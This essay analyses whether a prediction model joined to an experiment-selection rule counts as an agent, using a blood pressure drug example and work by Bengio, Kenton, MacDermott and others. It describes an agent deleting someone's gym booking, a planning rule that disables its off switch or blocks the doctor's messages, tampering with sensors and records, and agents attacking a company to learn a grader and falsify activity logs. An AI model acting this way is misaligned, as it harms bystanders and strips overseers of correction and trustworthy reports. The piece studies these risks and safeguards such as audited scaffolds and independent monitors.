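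Machines sometimes choose better than people. Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimisation program tried to raise the yield of a chemical reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth experiment the program was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In the yeast study, however, King and colleagues described their robot's selection strategy only as "competitive with human performance".

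Google DeepMind reports a single case involving its own agent, Co-Scientist. Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two existing drugs to test against liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did.

Someone or something has to choose experiments if science is to decide between theories that fit the existing data equally well. Choosing well reduces the number of tests needed, but this does not show that the chooser has to be a machine, let alone one trained to pursue goals. A technician could choose by hand the ten tests, each halving the remaining possibilities, that replace thousands of random ones.

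## Whether predictor and rule together count as an agent

A technician who chooses doses by repeated halving is an agent, whatever the method. When a program applies a rule to a predictor's answers instead, it is less obvious whether the program and the predictor together are one too. The strongest argument that they are starts from the standard definition in economics and computer science. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it in their 2025 paper, a rational agent acts as though it has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and preferences, in the form of numerical utilities, and it takes the actions that maximise expected utility. A model-based agent keeps these parts separate. It has a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to, and a procedure that picks the action with the highest expected utility. The combined system has a counterpart for each part:

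| Part of a model-based agent | Counterpart in the combined system |
|---|---|
| List of possible actions | Candidate set |
| World model, which gives the probability of each outcome | Predictor, which gives the probability of each theory and each result |
| Utility of each outcome | Gain in the log probability of the true theory |
| Procedure that picks the action with the highest expected utility | Selection rule |

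Only the third row needs an argument, because the formula for expected information gain contains entropies and no utilities.

### Information gain as utility

Bernardo supplied the missing utility in 1979. The usual advice was to choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but he observed that scientists rarely have a clear idea of how much they value their results. He solved this by treating the experimenter as a forecaster. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) sets out the steps. The experimenter picks an experiment, sees the result, states a probability for each theory and receives a score that depends on which theory is true. The score has to be strictly proper, meaning that only an honest forecast has the best expected score.

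The logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true theory is such a score. Suppose the experimenter's real probability for theory A is 0.9. Stating 0.9 has an expected score of −0.47 bits, while exaggerating to 0.99 lowers it to −0.68. An experiment is then worth the improvement in the score between the forecast before the result and the forecast after it, as Abdulsamad and colleagues define it:

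Utility = log₂ P(true theory, after the result) − log₂ P(true theory, now)

In the A/B example, each theory starts with a probability of 0.5. There is a 45% chance that A is true and the pacemaker trial comes out positive, which raises the probability of the true theory to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits. There is a 5% chance that A is true and the trial comes out negative, which lowers the probability of the true theory to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. The two cases in which B is true mirror these. The average change is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which equals the trial's expected information gain.

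The two quantities agree for every experiment. Let e be the experiment, r its result and t the true theory:

1. Expected utility of e = Σ P(t, r | e) × [log P(t | r, e) − log P(t)], summed over every pair of theory and result.
2. The term log P(t) does not depend on the result, and running an experiment does not change which theory is true. Summing this part over the results therefore leaves −Σ P(t) log P(t), which is H(now).
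3. In the other part, P(t, r | e) equals P(r | e) × P(t | r, e). Summing over the theories gives −H(after r) for each result, weighted by the chance of that result.
4. Expected utility of e = H(now) − Σ P(r | e) × H(after r), which is the formula for expected information gain.

By the classical definition, the combined system is a rational agent, but that definition is easy to satisfy. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), any criterion for choosing experiments in the decision-theoretic approach takes the form of an expected utility. A rule that picks the cheapest experiment has a utility equal to minus the cost. Even a program that always runs the second experiment on a list maximises a utility of 1 for that experiment and 0 for the others. Bengio and colleagues note broad agreement that agency involves more than maximising expected utility.

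The identity is still some reason to call the predictor and rule together an agent, because nobody has to invent the utility after the fact. The program that runs the second item never computes a utility, but the selection rule uses probabilities to compute a score that equals an expected utility, then picks the experiment with the highest score. Describing this in terms of beliefs and preferences matches the steps of the calculation.

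### Chess ratings and chess moves

One critic objected to Bengio and colleagues' contrast between a chess program and a log-likelihood classifier. People could easily train a classifier that only rates chess moves by quality. If someone then plays its top-rated move each time, the classifier becomes a chess player. The model itself is the same, and only the label on its outputs has changed. The critic concluded that we learn little about a system by finding some description under which it is not an agent.

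A defender answered that an agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them, so its outputs have to change with what people will do in response. A predictor that answers only according to what is true does not have this property, and acting on its answers does not create it. The defender accepted that a program connecting the predictor to the world in a loop could produce more agency. Another participant suggested that a model and a way of using it might together form an agent even if neither is one alone.

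The objection is stronger against the combined system than against the predictor. Rating a chess move as good assumes that the aim is to win, and scoring the pacemaker trial at 0.53 bits assumes that the aim is to find out how the drug works. The eight probabilities behind that score don't depend on any aim, since someone who wanted to learn as little as possible could use them to pick the urine test. The predictor therefore resembles the log-likelihood classifier, the list of scores resembles the ratings of chess moves, and running the top experiment resembles playing the top move.

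### A preference for one outcome over another

Bengio and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it favours one environmental outcome over another, all else being equal. The rule does not favour either theory. Swapping the labels A and B leaves all three scores unchanged, and learning that the drug widens the vessels counts exactly as much as learning that it slows the heart.

The rule selects some experiments over others, and its selection changes the state of the world. Because of the rule, the technician fits pacemakers instead of collecting urine, and the laboratory ends up full of mice with pacemakers. The rule is therefore goal-directed under a literal reading of the definition.

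The words "all else being equal" complicate this reading. The two experiments are not equal, because one is more informative. If two experiments are equally informative, the rule ranks neither above the other. It consistently ranks knowledge above ignorance, and experiments are only the means, so the question is whether that ranking counts as a goal. Bengio and colleagues treat a goal as an arbitrary choice between something and its negation. They exempt the log-likelihood classifier because its training objective follows naturally from making observations.

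That exemption does not seem to cover the rule. A model that observes data has to fit them, but observing data does not require seeking out the most informative data next. The rule is also easy to negate, since reversing one line of code would make it pick the least informative experiment. Bengio and colleagues add that a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of it. The predictor has no such state, but the rule's code stays the same from one cycle to the next. By their definition, the predictor has no goal, but the combined system has the goal of gaining knowledge about the question people gave it.

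### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different approach. Under what he calls the intentional stance, people predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Under the physical stance, they predict it from physical laws and how the thing is made. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone, but a desire to reach the ground would not explain the curve. A thermostat is on what the paper calls a "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

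Describing the combined system as wanting to know how the drug works correctly predicts that it will choose the pacemaker trial, and also predicts that it will stop repeating the trial once the answer is nearly certain. Anyone with the code and the eight probabilities can predict the same choices by arithmetic. But an observer with only the predictor's weights, which may number in the billions, would find the intentional description far shorter. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about AlphaGo's policy network, which only reacts to the board position but is easiest to describe as wanting to win. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes Dennett's view as saying that there is roughly no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

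Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into a probability. They describe a device by a function from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the utility it maximises, with some allowance for mistakes. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

where M(agent) is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed behaviour, and M(device) is the same for the device descriptions. They tried this on a triangle moving through a small simulated grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 900 times as probable as the device descriptions did. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still came out as an agent. One that ran in circles came out as a device, as did one that turned whenever it met a wall,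 although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

The result for the combined system depends on which device descriptions the comparison includes. Suppose the only agent description is "picks the experiment that reveals most about how the drug works", and the device description gives each of the three experiments an equal chance. After the system picks the pacemaker trial, the probability that it is an agent is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. After five such choices in different situations, each with three candidates, the probability is 0.996. If the device description is instead the rule's own formula, treated as a plain function from eight numbers to a choice, both descriptions predict every choice perfectly, and the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many choices are observed. Because its formula is short and readable, the rule is as borderline a case as the thermostat.

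*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can, in principle, separate agents from non-agents. It treats the intentional stance as optional and finds that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

### When the effects of an action change

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock of the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but only by accident. Behaviour is also weak evidence of agency when a system has few options. In the A/B example, a program that always ran the second item on the list would make the same first choice as the rule.

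Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing) if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice, between two squares that may contain cheese. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time, so it gets the cheese 70% of the time if it heads right and 30% if it heads left. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will head left instead. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would not change its behavior in response to someone widening the pipe.

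A similar test of the combined system changes what the pacemaker trial does. Suppose the supplier starts shipping faulty pacemakers that don't hold the heart rate steady, so the trial comes out positive half the time whichever theory is true. The trial can no longer help distinguish the theories, and the best remaining experiment is to compare old and young mice.

If the predictor's training ended before the change and nobody tells it about the fault, it still returns 0.9 and 0.1. The rule still picks the pacemaker trial, so the system is not an agent by this definition. If people retrain the predictor on the results of the faulty trials, its two probabilities move towards 0.5 and the rule eventually drops the trial, so the system is an agent when retraining is counted as part of it. It is also an agent when the designers are counted as part of it, because they would have built it differently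 if they had known about the fault.

Kenton and colleagues also judge the thermostat differently depending on whether its design process is included. If someone converts the heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat does not adapt, but its designers would have made a different one for a cooler. They argue that the relevant boundary for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created the system, and that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

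In an intermediate case, someone could tell the system about the fault by including it in the question. A good predictor would then return 0.5 and 0.5, and the rule would switch to the comparison of mice, although nothing inside the predictor had changed. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents partly because people usually adjust when told that their actions will have different effects. The informed system also meets that standard. A stricter reader could answer that only the system's input changed, while its policy, the fixed procedure that leads from questions to choices, stayed the same. The definition does not settle which reading is right for a system that takes in written context.

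Changing the rule should not change the answers of the predictor itself. Suppose the scaffold's programmer reverses the rule so that it picks the least informative experiment. If the predictor had the goal of getting the pacemaker trial run, it would have to change its answers to keep the trial selected. Under the consequence-invariant training of Bengio and colleagues, retraining on the same data would give the predictor no incentive to change its answers from 0.9 and 0.1.

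Kenton and colleagues also analyse a system that closely resembles a predictor with a rule. In actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. When they model the system in full detail, their method finds two agents, a critic that aims for accurate estimates and an actor that aims to act on them. They argue that an analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would incorrectly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world. When they merge the two parts, the method finds a single agent with an incentive to influence both the state of the world and the reward.

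This is a reason to judge the predictor and the rule together, but it does not make the predictor an agent, because a critic learns from the rewards that follow the actor's choices. Consequence-invariant training excludes that kind of feedback.

The verdict also depends on what the analyst includes in the model. If the analyst leaves out "knowledge about the drug" and keeps only the experimental records that lead to it, the method will identify the records as the system's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that the difference between a decision and a utility exists only relative to a choice of variables.

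### Goal-directedness as a number

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use Dennett's idea to measure how goal-directed a system is. A system is goal-directed towards some utility to the extent that the hypothesis that it pursues that utility predicts its choices. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness:

MEG = max over π of E[ Σ ( log π(choice) − log(1/n) ) ]

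Here n is the number of options, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system really does. Each π is a model of how a system with that utility might behave. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the system could reach, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that reaches it. For a single decision, these models have the form

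π(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

where β is the degree of rationality. The measure uses the β that predicts the system best and subtracts the accuracy of blind guessing. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats. One that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options.

The A/B example has three options, so the maximum is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10 nats. If the utility is information about how the drug works, the model gives the pacemaker trial a probability of one third when β is 0, 0.46 when β is 1, and 0.99 when β is 10. This probability approaches 1 as β grows, and since the rule always picks the pacemaker trial, it scores the full 1.10 nats.

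The rule scores 0 for a preference about which theory is true. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect, and no choice of experiment changes how the drug works. The rule also scores 0 for a preference for positive results, because all three experiments have a 50% chance of a positive result, so that preference would not predict any particular choice.

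The first of these zeros is weaker evidence than it appears. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that when a goal is out of reach, every behaviour scores 0 for it. So even a rule that gave extra credit for confirming A would score 0 for wanting A to be true. The better reason to call the fixed rule indifferent is that swapping A and B leaves its scores unchanged.

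A high score can mislead too. Suppose the pacemaker trial had a 95% chance of a positive result under A and a 40% chance under B. It would still be the most informative of the three, but also the most likely to come out positive, so the rule would score 1.10 for the goal of getting positive results. Only its choices in other situations could show that it does not have that goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well in the situations people happen to observe.

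The score also depends on the choice of variables. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for some utility defined on its own actions. "Wants to run the pacemaker trial" therefore scores 1.10 for the rule, and "wants to run the second item" scores the same for the program that always runs the second item. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness towards variables other than the actions, such as knowledge in this example.

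They also prove that if a choice affects a goal only through some intermediate step, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards that step. Here that step is the laboratory record of which experiment the technician ran and how it came out. A rule that scores highly for seeking knowledge must therefore score at least as highly for seeking certain laboratory records, even if it favors no theory over another.

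The score measures how strong the evidence for a goal is, not how strong or dangerous the goal is. If a second experiment were as informative as the pacemaker trial, picking the trial would be weaker evidence of seeking information, and the score would fall to 0.41. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated grid, where the score for the intended goal dropped as they made that goal easier to reach. The score also doesn't distinguish seeking information from avoiding it, so a rule that always picked the urine test, the least informative of the three, would also score 1.10.

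### Measures from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goals from ability by comparing a system's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random choice. If the task is to gain information about the drug, choosing randomly among the three experiments gains 0.19 bits on average. The rule gains 0.53 bits on that task, the most possible, so it scores 1.

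If the predictor wrongly returns 0.55 and 0.45 for the pacemaker trial, the rule picks the comparison of mice and gains less than random choice would. But the rule has made the best use of the probabilities it had, so it can still be fully goal-directed by this measure. An inaccurate predictor therefore makes the combined system less competent but not less of an agent.

Other researchers look for goals inside the network. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* trains classifiers to tell from a network's internal activity whether it was trained with sparse or dense feedback, and treats sparse feedback as the sign of goal-directedness. Such a test could be run on the predictor, but it would miss the combined system's preference for informative experiments because that preference is in the rule's code.

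Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either approach can be objective. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that goals come at different levels of detail, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, choosing the pacemaker trial is consistent with wanting to know how the drug works, how it works in mice, or whether heart rate matters. This problem is milder for a fixed rule than for a trained network, because people wrote down the question that the rule has to resolve. They also object that the causal models behind these measures assume a single agent in an otherwise random environment. This objection applies fully to a laboratory, where technicians, suppliers and rival laboratories all respond to one another.

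Some definitions written for AI products and regulation depend more on how a system is deployed. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. It looks for systems that pursue an objective, work out for themselves how to reach it, and affect the world with little or no human mediation. The rule pursues an objective and picks the means from a list. Its effects on the world are indirect if a technician decides whether to run each experiment, but the same predictor and rule would affect the world directly in a robotic laboratory that ran the experiments without human approval.

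*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. One part of the test rates a system's purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for self-directed agency across contexts. It checks whether the goal stays stable when the task is ambiguous or someone tries to redirect the system. The rule keeps the same criterion from cycle to cycle, which suggests more than pure reaction. But it does not resist redirection. If the doctor asks about salt loss instead, it immediately picks the urine test, so it would probably score low.

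*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), by an independent researcher, distinguishes autonomy within a task from dormancy between tasks. The combined system is dormant until someone gives it a question, and it never generates one itself.

Most of these definitions make the combined system an agent in a thin sense, with one goal: to resolve the question people gave it. Their verdicts on the A/B example are:

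| Definition or measure | What makes a system an agent | Verdict on predictor and rule together |
|---|---|---|
| Classical rational agent | It maximises expected utility | Yes, but so is any selection rule |
| Bengio and colleagues (2025) | It favours one environmental outcome over another, all else being equal | Yes for knowledge, and so for experiments; no for A or B |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Beliefs and desires help to predict it | Yes without access to the code; optional with it |
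| Orseau and colleagues | An agent description explains its behaviour better than a device description | 0.75 after one choice if devices choose blindly; 0.5 if the rule's formula counts as a device |
| Kenton and colleagues | It would choose differently if its actions had different effects | No if the predictor is frozen and nobody informs it; yes with retraining or the designers included |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A utility predicts its choices better than chance | 1.10 nats, the maximum, for information; 0 for whether A or B is true |
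| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | It makes full use of its capabilities for a task | 1, the score for full use |
| *The AI Agent Index* | It pursues an objective, finds its own means and acts with little human mediation | Partly with a technician; more fully in a robotic laboratory |
| Functional Intentionality Test | Its purpose stays stable under pressure | Probably a low score, because anyone can redirect it |

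## Whether the goal belongs to the person asking or to the system

Suppose the combined system counts as an agent in the thin sense, with the single goal of resolving the question people gave it. The dangers then depend on whose goal that is. If it belongs to the person asking, the main risk is that the person is careless or malicious. If it belongs to the code, the main risk is that the criterion is badly written. If it belongs to the system, the system may protect the goal against the people who set it, the danger that led Bengio to propose a predictor.

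### The person who asks

The first version of Bengio's 2023 post left the goals, the actions and the moral responsibility to people. The formula for expected information gain supports this view, because it can't be calculated until someone supplies a question. When the doctor asked about salt loss instead, the same rule picked a different experiment.

In the current version of the post, Bengio writes that people can use the question-answering network to direct actions if the question contains a goal and the sensor readings that the next action should depend on. Someone or something has to supply that goal and keep asking questions.

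One critic of the post argued that many people, including scientists, have poor ethics, and that the proposal would speed up technology without improving their ethics. The critic added that if AI came to reason about ethics better than people do, there would be little reason to withhold agency from it. A commenter replied that an AI going rogue and people misusing AI are separate problems, and that solving the first is worthwhile by itself. The reply seems right, because the critic objects to what people want and so accepts that the goals belong to people.

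The question is harder when a person supplies the goal but not the means. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the list, which moved the user up to third. He had not asked for this and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

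The user set the goal, but the agent chose how to pursue it. A fixed rule makes such surprises less likely if people also write the candidate set, because they have seen every option it could choose. This protection weakens once the set is too long for anyone to read.

### Audited code

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the objection that a competitive AI becomes an agent because it has to run experiments, gather information and adapt. They answered that agency can be placed in scaffold code or human processes outside the predictor, where the goals are explicit instead of hidden in learned weights.

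They accept audited criteria for the scaffold's choices, including how well the answers fit the fixed data, results on fixed sets of tests, and the predictor's own estimates of harm. They do not mention expected information gain, but they present these criteria only as examples.

Some choices remain even when every answer is honest. Suppose that publishing a 90% chance that a trial will finish would attract enough funding to make 90% correct, while publishing 20% would drive funders away and make 20% correct. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so the scaffold has to pick one, and Bengio and colleagues allow it to choose the one with the lower predicted probability of harm.

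They also set conditions for using tools, such as a database or a simulator. Each tool call must reduce the error in the answer to the current question. The predictor may receive the result only as information to take into account, and the calls must not train it to steer the world. If a trained component picks the tools, a call should count as a success when the predictor comes closer to its training target, regardless of the call's effects on the outside world.

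These conditions fit a simulation better than the pacemaker trial. The error is the gap between the predictor's answer and the correct probability given its data. Simulating a mouse's heart can narrow that gap, but the pacemaker trial adds new data, which changes the correct probability itself. The trial is easier to describe as an action by the scaffold or by people, and the 2026 paper does not attempt to design a scaffold that acts with full agency.

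The main argument for putting goals in code is that people can read, dispute and change a line of code, which they cannot do reliably with a preference spread across billions of weights. Lu and Bengio give the scaffold a larger role than the earlier papers did. It receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, while people define the goal, the limits, the unacceptable harms and the decisions that need their approval.

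However, an audit of the code reveals the criterion without revealing all its consequences. "Pick the most informative experiment" takes one line, but its effects depend on the rest of the laboratory. A scaffold may also contain more than readable code. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to call an untrusted agentic model and use the predictor to check that model's proposals, and they note that the whole system may then be agentic even if the predictor is not. Their safety theorem does not cover agentic scaffolds, which they leave to future work.

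The boundary of the system is also unclear. Lu and Bengio call it relative, because a model and its scaffold can together become one component of a larger system. A goal that someone types into the scaffold is outside the predictor but inside a system that includes the scaffold.

### The system itself

The third view came out of a debate about "tool AI". Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in 2011. Karnofsky developed the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he does. An observer could fit a utility function to its behaviour, but it has no utility that it tries to maximise.

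Google Maps shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Karnofsky agreed that general-purpose AI agents would be dangerous but thought it unnecessary to develop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a list of objections.

A contributor to *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* asked how a tool that someone orders to reach a goal differs from an agent that someone programs with the same goal. The distinction between pursuing one's own aims and someone else's makes sense for people, but a machine's aims come from someone else in both cases. The remaining difference is whether a person can intervene between the machine's choice and the action. For example, a driver can ignore the route that navigation software suggests, but the software in effect steers the car if the driver always follows it.

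Stuart Armstrong went further in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so for almost any goal the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which could instead lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

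In the discussion under the post, one participant objected that a tool is passive, and that if people tell it to do something finite and stop, it stops. The participant's example was Google Maps, which gives directions to the place the user asked for. The reply was that a tool could obey an instruction to propose one plan and then stop, and carrying out that plan could still turn the tool into an agent.

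Armstrong's argument applies only when the search over plans is wide enough to include plans about the tool itself. A rule that ranks three experiments on mice cannot select a plan that gives the tool a larger role. Bengio and colleagues conceded part of the point for wider searches in 2025. They wrote that if people ask the Scientist AI for plans of action, the risks of instrumental goals could return even without a reward function, because sampling plans that are likely to succeed might resemble maximising a reward. The third view therefore becomes stronger as the system has more options to choose from and people are less involved.

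### Closing the loop in stages

Another commenter on Armstrong's post asked how to prevent people from gradually turning a tool into an agent through small changes that each look sensible at the time. The laboratory testing the blood pressure drug could turn its tool into an agent this way in five stages.

At first, a researcher asks one question and receives one probability, and the predictor keeps nothing from the exchange. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor can count as acting indirectly even here, since people act on its answers. But no part of the arrangement scores what happens afterwards, so nothing in it creates a motive to keep resources or stay switched on.

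The researcher then gets a suggested experiment from the rule, runs it, and decides whether to go on. This adds memory because, although the predictor still starts afresh with every question, each question now includes the results so far. The same is true of the loop that the 2025 paper warned could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. Here a person adds the results to each new question and can stop at any time. Stopping does not lower any score, because the rule scores only the current experiment.

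After a few months, a busy researcher may simply approve whatever the rule picks. This extends the rule's reach, because its choices are usually carried out. If the rule picks one of 1,000 candidates, its choice takes about 10 bits to specify. The researcher's yes or no can add at most 1 bit, and adds only about 0.08 bits on average if she refuses one suggestion in a hundred. The rule then does nearly all the selecting, as in Armstrong's example of a tool whose advice people always follow. Her rare refusals could still matter greatly if they stop the dangerous experiments.

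In the fourth stage, a robotic laboratory runs the experiments without approval, and the guardrail becomes the last check. Bengio and colleagues warn that many individually acceptable steps could add up to a larger effect. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1%, and each of 20 experiments raises its log-odds by 0.2. Each experiment passes a guardrail with a threshold of 1, but if the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 4 and the chance of an accident reaches about 36%. One possible remedy in the 2026 paper is a total risk budget that the scaffold divides among the steps.

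The guardrail also depends on inaction being safe. Withholding an answer usually is, but a robot that stops halfway through fitting a mouse with a pacemaker may kill it. The designers therefore have to specify a safe fallback for each kind of experiment.

A rule that looks only one experiment ahead gives the system no reason to protect itself, even in a robotic laboratory. If the pacemaker trial were certain to destroy the computer afterwards, the trial would still score 0.53 bits. Such a rule is more likely to lead to wasting resources than hoarding them. A commenter under Armstrong's post imagined a machine asked to solve one problem as cheaply as possible. The machine sells a part it does not need for that problem, although its owner may need the part the next day.

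The motive to keep resources can appear in the fifth stage, when the rule plans several steps ahead. The expected gain is 0.53 bits from one pacemaker trial, 0.74 in total from two and 0.86 from three. If the laboratory has enough mice for only one trial, a one-step rule never orders more, because ordering mice gives no information about the drug. A rule that plans three steps does order them, as a sensible researcher would, because a second trial raises the total from 0.53 to 0.74 bits.

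The same arithmetic can favour avoiding shutdown. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will switch the program off after the first step, and the candidate set includes disabling the switch, which takes one step. The best plans of each kind then have these expected gains:

| Steps planned | Start with the pacemaker trial | Start by disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
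| 2 | 0.64 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 0.70 bits | 0.74 bits |

A rule that plans three steps disables the switch first. Nobody wrote a goal of staying on, and the predictor's answers were all honest. The numbers are the same if there is instead a 50% chance that the doctor will change the question to salt loss, and the rule can block the doctor's messages. The system would then act to keep pursuing a question the doctor had dropped. The doctor wrote the goal but could no longer withdraw it, so calling it the doctor's goal would be misleading.

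People could prevent this by leaving the switch and the messages out of the candidate set, or by making the rule score every plan as if the program were certain to keep running with the same question. With the second change, three trials would score 0.86 bits and disabling the switch followed by two trials would still score 0.74, so the rule would start with a trial. Both changes are short and readable, which favours putting the goal in audited code. But the auditors have to work out what the rule would do over its whole planning horizon, because the line of code for maximising information looks as harmless for three steps as for one.

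### Tampering with the source of information

A rule for choosing experiments can go wrong even without planning ahead, because an experiment can score well by altering the source of the information. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 discussion of experimental design that the AI might try to tamper with the sources of information gain.

Some tampering gives an experiment an expected gain of 0. Suppose a candidate experiment includes rewriting the laboratory's record so that it always shows a fall in blood pressure. A predictor with this information assigns a positive result a probability of 1 under both theories, so the result can't help distinguish them.

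The formula offers no such protection if the predictor has no information that a sensor has been altered. A robot might adjust one so that every mouse appears to respond. The predictor would still return 0.9 and 0.1 for the pacemaker trial, and the trial would still score 0.53 bits. The result would then raise the probability of the vessel theory to 0.9, although the trial had provided no evidence about the drug.

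Tampering can increase measured information gain even when the predictor is fully informed, if the question is about something the experiment can change. Bernardo's argument that information gain is a kind of expected utility relies on the experiment not changing the true answer. That condition holds for a question about how a drug works, but not for one about whether most mice in a colony will have high blood pressure next month. If the chance is 50%, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Giving every mouse a large dose of the drug might make normal pressure certain. Subtracting the uncertainty afterwards from the uncertainty now would then give a gain of 1 bit, even if nobody measured anything.

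Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes the general problem that simplifying or controlling the world can make questions about it easier to answer. An AI's responses might also manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions. A better formula for the mouse colony compares how uncertain people would be with and without the measurement, assuming in both cases that the mice have received the drug. The drug makes the outcome certain anyway, so under this formula the measurement adds 0 bits.

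This correction does not stop a rule from obtaining real information by bad means. If a rival laboratory has already settled how the drug works, breaking into its server could yield nearly 1 bit of information, more than any experiment on the list. Lu and Bengio recount a similar case from 2026, in which AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked and make their results appear legitimate. The agents also developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of those examined had tried this on a small scale. Because these agents had tasks to complete, the case shows what tampering can look like but not how often a fixed rule would select it.

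As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people exclude hacking from what an experiment may do and model the AI's computations as outside the hypothetical world in which the experiment takes place. In practice, each question to the predictor might include the premise that nothing in the experiment can affect the computers running the system. If a candidate experiment would overwrite the predictor's files to favour one theory, the predictor would forecast the results as though the files stayed intact, so overwriting them would add nothing to the score.

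The premise protects the computers, but the sensor, the laboratory's record and the technician remain inside the hypothetical world. At least one of them has to, because results must reach the system somehow. Much therefore depends on the ban on hacking, and someone has to define what it covers. Adjusting a sensor is often ordinary maintenance, but it can be tampering if it makes every mouse appear to respond.

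A false premise can also make a predictor miss real dangers. If an experiment might overload the building's power supply and damage the computers, a predictor that assumes the computers are safe will leave that damage out of its forecast. The guardrail therefore has to estimate harm without the premise. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for other hypothetical questions, in which one instance of the Scientist AI answers and a second assesses what would happen if people saw the answer.

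The premise may even contradict the data. The records of a robotic laboratory might show that earlier experiments changed the files on the system's computers, which would be impossible if no experiment could affect them. The predictor has to estimate

P(answer | premise) = P(answer and premise) / P(premise)

If the premise is impossible given the data, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so the objective no longer prevents the predictor from giving answers that influence events. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable. Rejecting them is cautious, but it could leave a highly automated laboratory without answers in the situations where it most needs protection from tampering.

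Lu and Bengio recommend a safeguard that does not depend on the predictor accepting a premise. A separate monitor receives copies of the system's actions, network traffic and observations through a one-way channel, and sends reports to people by a path the system cannot reach. In the blood pressure laboratory, such a monitor could show that a robot had adjusted the sensor before the trial, even if the recorded results looked normal.

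## Why the most informative experiment is often an extreme one

A selection rule can pick a drastic experiment even when the sensors are accurate and people have checked the code line by line. Theories that make almost the same predictions under ordinary conditions may make very different ones at a very high dose. A rule that picks the experiment where predictions differ most would then pick the high dose, even though nothing in the calculation favours harm.

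### A dose with no upper limit

Suppose researchers know that the blood pressure drug works and now want to know how strong it is. They assume that its effect is proportional to the dose:

fall in pressure = a × x + noise

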